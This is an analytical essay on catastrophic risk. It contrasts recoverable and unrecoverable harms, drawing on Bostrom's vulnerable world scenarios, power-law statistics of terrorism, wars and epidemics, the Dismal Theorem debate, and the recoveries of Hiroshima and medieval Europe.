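# Bounded and Unbounded Harm: When Societies Can Learn from Attacks and When They Cannot

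## Two kinds of danger and two ways of governing them

Attacks differ in the most damage they can do. A truck bomb can bring down a building, a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and a single release of a contagious pathogen could reach every country. Researchers who study catastrophic risk use this difference to consider how societies should protect themselves. Societies have learned to live with fires, crashes and epidemics largely by suffering them and then changing what they do. People disagree about whether this approach will work against the worst weapons that technology may put within reach of small groups, and the answer affects how much freedom and privacy a society can keep.

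Suppose that over ten years a government faces twenty plots to set off a nuclear bomb in a city. It also faces twenty plots to release an engineered pathogen that passes easily between people, kills many of those it infects and has no vaccine. The police stop nineteen plots of each kind, so one bomb goes off and one pathogen gets out. (The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses a similar pair, in which the attackers' effort is the same and only the damage differs.)

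Relief and early repairs in Hiroshima depended on people and places that the bomb had not touched. Between 90,000 and 166,000 people died within four months, out of a population of about 345,000, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* from RERF, the foundation that follows the survivors' health. Yet trains were running to less damaged stations nearby on the day of the bombing, and part of a streetcar line reopened three days later. Officials handed out rice balls and dried bread from the countryside, according to the City of Hiroshima's *Postwar Hiroshima*. A Red Cross delegate brought about 15 tons of medical supplies in September, and later relief came from American religious groups and from Japanese emigrants in Hawaii and South America.

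Recovery was slow and miserable for many. In December 1945, 86 per cent of 1,000 residents surveyed by a newspaper said starvation was imminent. But by April 1958 the city's population and industrial output had passed their prewar levels, according to the City of Hiroshima's photographic history of the rebuilding.

A pathogen that spreads worldwide may leave no such outside. Two laboratory accidents show how much an outbreak's reach depends on whether the germ passes from person to person. In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which hardly ever spreads that way. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, though the true figures are unknown, and most of the patients lived or worked within four kilometers of the plant. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread rapidly around the world. *Epidemiological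 indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) attributes its return to an accidental release during laboratory work. That flu was mild in most of the young people who caught it. People who study biological weapons worry about a pathogen that combines the reach of the flu with the deadliness of the anthrax. Neither accident involved one, so the pathogen in the example remains hypothetical.

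### What success rates and costs leave out

The government in the example stopped 95 per cent of the bomb plots and the same share of the pathogen plots. After a bomb attack succeeds, investigators can trace where the group got its fissile material and close that route, and the police may stop all twenty plots in the next decade. But a successful pathogen attack may leave no police force to investigate it.

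Comparing the costs of attack and defense also fails to distinguish the two kinds of danger. Offense dominance is a condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, and definitions differ on how to measure it. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) is about wars between states and defines it by how easy conquest is. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on emerging technologies, uses the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. If an invasion costs three times as much as repelling it, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If each of the forty plots costs its planners one million dollars and the government spends three million to counter each one, the balance is 1:3 and favors offense equally for the bomb and the pathogen. The ratio would be the same whether the pathogen killed ten people or a billion.

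Some writers count damage as part of the offense-defense balance. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that the phrase can refer to expense, extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion or inconvenience, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and states that a shift toward offense makes harms "more likely or more damaging". The distinction between likelihood and damage matters because a country can endure more small attacks, despite the losses, but may not survive a single attack of a much worse kind, however rare.

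Anyone who judges a technology to be offense-dominant therefore also has to ask how bad one successful attack can be. Spray paint favors the attacker, since it takes a minute to deface a wall and an afternoon to clean it, but few people would accept house searches to stop graffiti. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes severity a separate test. It would let technology that favors defense spread widely, and would restrict technology that is both offense-dominant and catastrophic.

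### Ceilings and recovery

The damage ceiling of an attack is the most harm that an attack of its kind can do, whatever the attacker intends. A man may want to kill everyone in a city, but he cannot do it with a knife. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) makes the related suggestion that one could judge a defense by how much it reduces the maximum possible damage, regardless of likelihood.

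The per-incident ceiling is the most harm that one successful attack can do, and the total ceiling is the most that all attacks of that kind can do together over a stated period. For nuclear weapons, the two differ greatly. Bostrom proposes counting civilization as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the people now alive is about 1.2 billion. At Hiroshima's death toll, it would take between 7,000 and 14,000 bombs to kill that many directly. The real number would be much lower, because most modern weapons are far larger and so many explosions would also wreck food supplies and governments. A terrorist group with one bomb would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold, but the United States and the Soviet Union had far more than enough weapons to pass it in 1986, when they held some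 70,000 warheads between them.

Harm is bounded if its worst possible total falls well short of devastating civilization. Most cyberattacks to date fit this definition. Lohn notes that many analysts regard their effects as small and reversible, but he adds that a cyberattack could in principle set off a disaster in almost any other domain.

Unbounded harm is harm with no known limit short of civilization or humanity as a whole. It need not be infinite, and whether a harm counts as unbounded depends on what people know at the time. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until his colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not, the danger from the first test had no known limit, even though the test could never have ignited the atmosphere. Research can also move a harm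 from bounded to unbounded by revealing a danger that nobody had suspected.

Harm is recoverable, whatever its size, if the society struck survives, can rebuild and can correct what failed. Hiroshima's destruction was recoverable in this sense, which does not mean it was tolerable. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, draws a similar line between endurable and terminal harms, and also warns that an endurable disaster can be horrible. Whether a harm is recoverable also depends on who must recover, since a genocide that annihilates a people is terminal for that people even though humanity goes on.

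The most extreme harm is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Civilizational devastation is less severe, and the world might recover from it. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed roughly half its population. But it would be reckless to assume that the world could recover from a harm with no known limit.

### Learning afterwards or preventing beforehand

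Trial and error means governing a danger by allowing an activity, watching what goes wrong and correcting it. An accident with the polio vaccine is one example. In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold batches that still contained live virus, which severely paralyzed 164 people and killed 10. The company withdrew the vaccine that month, and Dhawan and colleagues describe how the episode reshaped vaccine policy. Later children benefited from lessons learned only after others had been harmed.

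Preventive control means measures meant to stop every attack of a kind before the first one succeeds. Some scientists are calling for similar restraint on mirror bacteria, before there has been any case to learn from. These are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, which could make them dangerous to people, animals and plants. Researchers think that someone could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years. *Microbial Primer*, a review, concludes that neither laboratory containment nor countermeasures can currently reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of symposia in Japan, reports that a group of scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispel the concerns.

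Societies can learn from near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not, partly by chance. Archives that opened after the Cold War contain records of incidents that seem to have brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, though scholars still dispute how close.

A warning shot is a limited disaster that reveals a greater danger while there is still time to act. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. The accident showed the public how far fallout could spread, and a petition in Japan against atomic and hydrogen bombs gathered 25 million signatures.

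### The central claim and what turns on it

The central claim is that societies can govern recoverable harms by learning from them, but must prevent unrecoverable harms before the first one happens. Bostrom made the second point in 2002, when he wrote of existential risks that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". The Course Correct similarly argues that developers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing what fails, but cannot do so where an early failure might be catastrophic.

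Many political choices depend on whether this is right and on which dangers belong in which category. The most intrusive of these concerns surveillance. A society can deal with recoverable harms mostly through investigation and punishment after the fact, and can leave most people unwatched. If even one successful attack would be unacceptable, the authorities have to find every plotter in advance. Bostrom thinks that if a technology let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily obtained materials, civilization would need real-time surveillance everywhere in the world, in some scenarios before anyone had invented the technology. He also lists milder measures against narrower dangers. In biology, these include background checks on the staff of certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine.

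Those who accept the claim also tend to favor stronger international institutions, even though these would somewhat limit national sovereignty, because one country's strict rules are little protection if a group can prepare a worldwide attack in the country next door. Bostrom argues that people who value that sovereignty might reasonably give it up if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. His argument depends on that condition, and he regards it as an open question whether technology will ever put the world in that position.

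Governments can also restrict technology itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to track advanced AI chips and keep the most capable AI systems out of terrorists' hands, much as states already guard the materials for nuclear weapons. Restrictions could also extend to basic science. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) writes that for most of his life he believed the world was friendly, meaning that science is good on balance and governments need only ban plainly harmful applications, such as leaded gasoline and asbestos. Nobody thought of banning the chemistry behind them. He now takes seriously the possibility that some discoveries would be ruinous once made, and he doubts that open, aggressive exploration of basic science can remain the norm forever. He does not claim to know what should replace it, or when.

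## What limits the damage an attack can do

Whether a discovery would be ruinous depends on how much harm one use of it can do and how many people can use it. Bostrom varies these separately in three imaginary scenarios. In "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, weaker than the one dropped on Hiroshima. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people working for a year can make a pathogen that would kill billions if released in one place.

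Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction in his "moderately easy nukes" scenario, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. He expects the pathogen to destroy civilization within a few years, because one successful attack by one group would be enough. The groups he has in mind include Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

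"Easy nukes" is the less obvious case, because its per-incident ceiling is a single city. A lone attacker could hardly devastate civilization, since he would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. In a large enough population, somebody will want to do almost anything, whether out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion or out of curiosity. The total ceiling can therefore pass the threshold of civilizational devastation even though no single attack comes near it.

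### How many attackers it would take

Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is about 8.2 billion, comes to 1.23 billion deaths. If each attack kills a million people, reaching that number takes 1,230 attacks. If one person in a million were willing to carry out an attack, there would be 8,200 willing attackers. That is more than six times the number needed, provided that all of them can get the weapon and each uses it once.

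Most of them could not get a real weapon of this kind. The table shows what happens as access narrows.

| Share of willing people who can get the weapon | Attacks | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,100 | 4.1 billion | 50% |
| 15% | 1,230 | 1.23 billion | 15% |
| 10% | 820 | 820 million | 10% |
| 1% | 82 | 82 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 8 | 8.2 million | 0.1% |

The total drops below the threshold once fewer than 15 per cent of willing people can get the weapon. At 1 per cent, the toll is still a little above that of the Second World War. The first and last columns match only because of the round numbers in the example. In general, the share of the world killed equals the share of people who are willing, times the share of those who have access, times the deaths per attack. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, the attacks would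 kill 10 per cent of the world even with universal access, which is still under the threshold. Any one of the 8,200 could cross the threshold alone if each attack killed billions.

This arithmetic assumes that willingness is fixed and unrelated to access, and both assumptions are doubtful. Bostrom expects the first attack to spread the idea everywhere, which would probably add attackers. People who want to kill on this scale would also seek out the skills. But police would stop some plots, and people would flee the cities, so later bombs would kill fewer people. Flight would also do damage. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, so civilization could fail his second test, the lasting loss of half of world output, long before the 1,230th bomb.

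### What sets a ceiling and what removes it

The damage a bomb can do is limited by the energy it releases. Blast spreads in three dimensions, so its radius grows only with the cube root of the energy. The Bikini hydrogen bomb released about a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, so it would flatten an area about a hundred times as large. Energy does little to limit the number of bombs, though. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to one kiloton would cost around 50,000 dollars, and that one American bomb, the B83, cost only about 8,000 dollars per kiloton. Such weapons are scarce because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult to produce.

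People can also miscalculate a physical limit. The Bikini bomb's explosion was far larger than its designers predicted because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute, but the other contributed even more.

The number of targets also limits the damage. The United Nations counted 548 cities with at least a million inhabitants in 2018, home to about 1.7 billion people. The attackers in the 1,230-attack example would therefore run out of places where a bomb could kill a million people, unless they struck the largest cities repeatedly.

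Separation by distance or incompatible machinery also limits damage. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) observe that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not people living in Australia. They doubt that anyone today could feel as safe from a war in the Middle East.

A weapon that spreads is not limited by the energy it starts with, because it draws more from what it finds. Nielsen imagines a planet with sand made of magnesium grains and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take the oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and one strong spark, with a little oxygen to start it, could set the sand on fire. The inhabitants could not predict the damage from the energy of the spark.

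A pathogen also uses its hosts to reproduce, so the most damage it can do depends on who can catch it. Nielsen stresses that this is partly a matter of how well existing immune systems can respond, not just of physics. The influenza strain that returned in 1977 mostly infected people under about 25, because many older people had been exposed to it before it vanished in the 1950s. If it had returned fifty years later, far fewer people would have had that protection.

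Harms that look separate can occur together if they depend on the same thing. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of American mortgages before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks seemed to have spread their risk by holding very large numbers of mortgages, but all the loans depended on house prices, and hundreds of thousands defaulted in a single year. By contrast, an insurer can cover thousands of homes against fire because a fire in one street seldom means a fire in another, unless an earthquake starts them all.

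Finally, an attack can lead to more harm than its weapon can do directly, because other people may respond in ways that multiply the harm. In June 1914 a nineteen-year-old with a pistol killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo. Historians argue over how far the murders caused the First World War, but governments used them as grounds for going to war, and the war killed about 15 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate. A terrorist's nuclear bomb could have a similar effect if the country it struck blamed a nuclear-armed rival.

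### Two software failures that stopped short

Computer networks combine several of these features. Malicious software spreads, and many companies depend on the same programs, yet losses so far have stayed far below a level that would threaten civilization. In June 2017, Russian military hackers sent destructive software, later known as NotPetya, to Ukrainian firms through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from each infected computer to others on the network before locking the computer by scrambling its data. Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine soon found it in their systems in other countries. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The drugmaker Merck lost about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million.

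The other case was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the crash directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

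These sums are large for the companies but tiny compared with annual world output, which is around 110 trillion dollars. The second of Bostrom's tests is the destruction of half of that output for ten years, which would take the equivalent of fifteen NotPetyas every day.

The damage was limited partly because each incident could reach only some machines. NotPetya searched local networks rather than the whole internet, so it mainly reached firms that used the Ukrainian program or had links to firms that did. CrowdStrike's update crashed only Windows machines that ran its product and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

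Luck also helped. NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the directory that Maersk needed to run its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken its machine offline before the attack, and Maersk rebuilt the network from that copy. CrowdStrike's faulty update left customers' data intact, so technicians could usually repair a computer by deleting one file. A saboteur who controlled the same update channel might have erased the disks.

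NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so neither shows how bad a deliberate attack could be. Separate networks and varied software would probably limit the damage from an attack on offices. It is harder to be confident that the damage would be limited if an attack shut down electricity for months, because almost every other sector depends on it.

### What past attacks reveal

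The worst attacks on record don't show how much damage an attack can do if the severity of attacks follows a power law. Records are a better guide to the limits of quantities such as human height. The tallest person ever measured stood 2.72 meters, and nobody expects to meet someone twice as tall. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) explain the difference by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law, with about the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the record holder, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

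In a power law, the probability of an event of size x is proportional to 1/x^α, at least above some minimum size. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, with more very large events. The share of events larger than x is proportional to 1/x^(α−1). With an exponent of 2.4, events above a given size are about 25 times as common as events above ten times that size, since 10^1.4 is about 25.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) shows that a power-law distribution has infinite variance if its exponent is 3 or less, and also an infinite mean if its exponent is 2 or less. Any actual list of events has a finite average, but if the distribution's mean is infinite, that average never settles as the list grows, because sooner or later a new event is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

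A long history also tends to contain worse attacks than a short one, even if the attackers and their weapons haven't changed. If each of n attacks has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding some size, about one of them should exceed it. For a power law with exponent α, that size grows as n^(1/(α−1)). With an exponent of 2.4, ten times as many attacks make the typical worst attack about five times as deadly. With an exponent of 2, they make it ten times as deadly, and below 2 its death toll grows faster than the number of attacks.

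Clauset and colleagues looked for this pattern in a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed someone. The average deadly attack killed about four people. The worst, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. (The database lists the attack on the Pentagon and the crash in Pennsylvania separately.) Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, a power law with an exponent of about 2.4 fitted the death tolls well. The attack on New York lay on the same curve as bombings that killed a few dozen, so it was not a statistical outlier.

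In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) then asked how likely such an attack had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the one on New York. From the rest they drew thousands of random samples, putting each attack back after drawing it so that the samples differed. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 or more people, and averaged the results.

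In those forty years, 994 attacks killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 2.4, the chance that such an attack kills at least 2,749 is roughly (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 attacks kills that many is therefore about 32 per cent.

The full method put the probability at 30 or 35 per cent for a power law, depending on where the tail begins. Two other curves, whose tails thin out faster, gave 19 and 11 per cent, and the data could not show which curve was right. All these probabilities are too high to call the attack a freak event. Apart from the New York attack, the worst in the data was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. Taking that as the maximum would have underestimated the deaths in New York by a factor of more than five.

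The estimates are much less precise than they look. When Clauset and Woodard used another database, with a broader definition of terrorism, the chance was 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the assumptions. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was between 4 and 12 per cent. With 2,000 a year it was between 19 and 46 per cent, and with 10,000 it was between 64 and 94 per cent.

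Other statisticians objected to the method itself. Paddock (2013), introducing the published discussion in *Editorial*, reports that some questioned whether terrorist attacks can be treated as independent draws from a single distribution. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, saw a problem in predicting rare events from their history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept part of this criticism. Their method assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same, which they write is unlikely in the long term because technology and politics change.

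That concession matters a great deal for the ceiling because the record comes almost entirely from guns and explosives, and so provides little evidence about weapons that nobody has used. Clauset and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, counting the injured as well as the dead. The exponent was 2.6 for knives, 2.5 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. If that last figure were right, about one chemical or biological attack in a hundred would kill or injure 10,000 people or more. But it rests on 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest, the one in Tokyo, is known to be too high. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the estimate to one attack in 16 or one in 600.

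Even the attack on New York may have killed far fewer people than the same attackers could have killed that day. They struck in the morning, before many office workers had arrived. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigated the collapse of the towers, estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if the buildings had been full.

Accidents follow the same pattern. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, then the largest spill in American waters. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon well spilled 4.9 million barrels, nearly twenty times as much, which there was little reason to expect from the earlier record.

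### Every tail ends somewhere

One objection to using a power law is that it has no upper limit, whereas any real weapon can kill only so many people. The curve for knife attacks gives a small probability to a stabbing with 10,000 victims, which is impossible. A truck can carry only so much explosive, a building can hold only so many people, and even a plague cannot kill more people than exist. Strictly speaking, then, the mean and the worst case are always finite.

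The objection is correct, and Cirillo and Taleb account for it in their study of war. They collected 565 armed conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 dead. Their estimates correspond to an exponent of about 1.6 or 1.7 in Newman's notation, low enough to make the mean infinite. They note that if the mean were infinite, the annihilation of humanity would be a matter of time. Since no war can kill more than everyone, they stretch the scale of death tolls so that the world's population lies at infinity, while tolls far below it hardly change. They fit the curve on the stretched scale and then convert the result back.

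This gives what they call a shadow mean, an average that allows for wars that could happen but have not. They first scaled each conflict to today's population. Among conflicts that would then have killed at least 145,000 people, the historical average is about 18 million deaths, and the shadow mean is about 37 million. Including the physical limit makes the average finite, but it is still about twice the historical average.

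The limit does not appear in the data. The deadliest conflict in the collection, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China in the second and third centuries, killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive. That is more than Bostrom's 15 per cent, and the armies had no gunpowder, though the killing took decades. The figure may be badly wrong. Cirillo and Taleb warn that scholars long inferred the death toll of a later Chinese rebellion from tax censuses, and a census count also falls when there are fewer officials to carry it out.

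Wars that killed at least five million people, by counts not adjusted for population, came 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that decades without such a war cannot show whether these wars have become less likely.

Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis for disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), using 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few enormous plagues account for most of the deaths. The exponent was again below 2. They argue that no statistical model could distinguish a tail that stops at the world's population from one that never stops, because the largest toll in the data, around 150 million, is so far below that limit.

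*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) disputes the heavy tail. Corral fitted the same epidemics with a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean and in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. He then ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on 72 random numbers drawn from this distribution, and the results looked much like those for the real epidemics. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included the smaller ones.

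Corral shows that the data cannot establish an infinite mean, but his own fitted curve still implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the historical average. Roughly half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Capping their deaths at the world's population lowers the average to about 14 million. Under either his curve or one with an infinite mean, the worst epidemic so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible.

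The objection establishes that a limit exists, but estimating it requires an understanding of the weapon. A knife attack cannot have 10,000 victims, whatever the curve implies. For a new pathogen, the only limit anyone can state with confidence may be the number of people alive, which is so high that the harm is unbounded for policy purposes.

### Infinite expected loss

Economists sometimes use "unbounded loss" in a stronger sense, to mean that the expected loss is infinite. The expected loss from a danger is the sum of every possible loss, each multiplied by its probability, and under some assumptions that sum has no limit. Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on climate change, proved a result of this kind and called it the Dismal Theorem. If the theorem applies, ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down, because avoiding the danger is worth any price.

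Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains the idea with a building code. Suppose planners prepare for any earthquake with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year by banning construction within 100 meters of the fault. They then consider rarer and rarer earthquakes. Usually the required distance soon stops changing. In the dismal case it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and no best policy exists.

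The infinity comes from how the theory values what people lose, not from the number of deaths, which cannot exceed the population. Many economists measure well-being with a function in which each further fall in consumption does more harm than the last. In the common version that Weitzman uses, well-being goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus shows in a simplified model that the result then depends on whether, for deeper collapses, the probability shrinks faster than the loss of well-being grows.

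His two numerical examples show that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce the dismal result. In the first, a collapse that leaves a tenth as much consumption is about 316 times less likely and about 32 times more painful. Each tenfold drop therefore adds a tenth as much expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. In the second, people are more averse to risk and the tail is fatter. Each tenfold drop makes the collapse 100 times less likely but 316 times more painful, so each adds more expected loss than the last and the total has no limit.

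Nordhaus thinks the assumption about near-zero consumption is unrealistic. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. A society that regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad would pay even if the probability of impact were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He suggests treating such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

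He also notes that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid too large to stop might make the expected loss infinite, but that would be no reason to spend money on it, since spending would not reduce the loss. To justify a measure, one has to show how much it would reduce the danger.

Nordhaus compared two databases of past collapses in consumption and found that their tails did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply. He concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date", but urged close attention to rare disasters. His evidence has a gap, because no database of past collapses can include one that left nobody to record it.

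Once the worst outcome has a finite value, its probability matters again. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone now alive amounts to 8,200 expected deaths a year. A government can compare that number with the expected deaths from other dangers and decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. The number is much higher if it also counts the generations that would never be born.

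## What makes a harm recoverable

An expected death toll does not measure whether the survivors can rebuild their society. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but a massacre of five hundred people may permanently end a culture if they were the last to speak its language and keep its customs.

Bostrom separates a harm's size from its recoverability with a grid. One axis is scope, the number of people affected, which can be personal, local or global. The other is intensity, how badly each person is affected, which can be endurable or terminal. A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. The table gives examples of all six combinations, some of them Bostrom's.

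| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A broken leg | Death, or a lifetime in prison |
| Local | The bombing of Hiroshima | A genocide that annihilates a people |
| Global | A world war with conventional weapons | Human extinction |

A harm can be terminal without killing anyone, since Bostrom also counts permanent enslavement. The same event can also be endurable for one group and terminal for another. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. He suggests that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit. Hiroshima recovered, which is a reason to doubt that nuclear bombing is always terminal for a city, but such a war would strike many cities at once, with larger weapons, and leave fewer people to send help.

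### Recovery of what, for whom and by when

The date of Hiroshima's recovery depends on the measure. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, put the city's population at 136,518 in November 1945 and 357,287 in 1955, slightly more than before the bomb. By that count the city recovered in ten years, but it took about twenty to reach the population it would have had if its prewar growth had continued.

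The center, which the bomb had leveled, filled up sooner. Takeda and Yamagishi compared 174 city blocks to estimate how much of its lost population density each had regained by 1950, relative to the rest of the city. On a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery), their estimate was 0.71. It rose to between 0.74 and 0.90 when they accounted for factors such as each block's location and prewar growth.

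The city recovered, but its population count does not reflect the loss of the families who had lived there. Nearly everyone within a kilometer of the explosion died, so most of the people living in the center in 1950 must have come from somewhere else.

It was not obvious that anyone would move back to the center of Hiroshima. There were rumors that nothing would grow in the city for 75 years, and its 1947 reconstruction budget covered about 2.5 per cent of the estimated cost. Takeda and Yamagishi explain the return by the advantages of density: shops want customers nearby, and workers want employers nearby. In their model, the center does not recover without these advantages. With them, people move back if they expect others to do so, and otherwise the center stays empty. Several things may have led people to expect others to return, including the city's published plan, the tram network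 and the survival of property titles, even when the owners had died. Nobody can observe the outcome that did not happen, so the role of expectations is plausible but unproven.

Unlike the bomb, the Black Death killed people but left buildings, land and livestock intact. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, use a conservative estimate that about 40 per cent of Europeans died. On average, cities had regained their earlier populations by 1500, a century and a half later, but recovery varied widely. Winchester fell from between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague to 3,000 in 1377 and never regained its former standing, while Hamburg and Liège grew rapidly.

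Some survivors ended up better off. Real wages in England fell by about 20 per cent in the first two years, because farms and markets had stopped working, but then rose until the middle of the next century. In Spain, income per person fell. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the plague. Their neighbors blamed them for the disease and killed or expelled half of those communities. Europe's population figures for 1500 do not show this persecution.

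A society can also regain its population and wealth without becoming any safer. Nobody in the fourteenth century knew what caused the plague, and it kept coming back for about 250 years. Even so, in 1377 the Adriatic port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to quarantine travelers. To do that, the city needed people who remembered earlier outbreaks and a government that could still make and enforce rules, but it did not need to have regained its old population.

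The losses that most damage a society's ability to learn by trial and error may barely show up in economic statistics. Suppose an attack kills a country's few disease investigators and destroys their laboratories and records, but leaves its factories intact. Output could return to normal within a year, but the same attack would probably succeed again. A country that lost half its factories and kept its investigators would be much poorer but better able to stop the next attempt.

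### Would civilization recover from a collapse?

Hiroshima could rebuild after the atomic bomb with help from the rest of Japan, and medieval Europe still had its fields and towns after the Black Death. There is no such record of recovery for the worst cases. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, no collapse in history has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population.

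Writers also mean different things by collapse. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits this definition, and the city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later. MacAskill uses the word for a more drastic loss, after which society can no longer make most industrial technology.

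The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover at 1 in 6. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a figure of 1 in 2 in 2003. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord explains that his estimate is lower because Rees was counting any collapse of civilization, including one after which "things might pick up". Ord does not expect even a severe pandemic to end civilization, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Undark (2020).

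In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez tried to work out how many people would have to die before the survivors died out too. She thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half the world died and very unlikely if 90 per cent did, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She still thinks it fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving about 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

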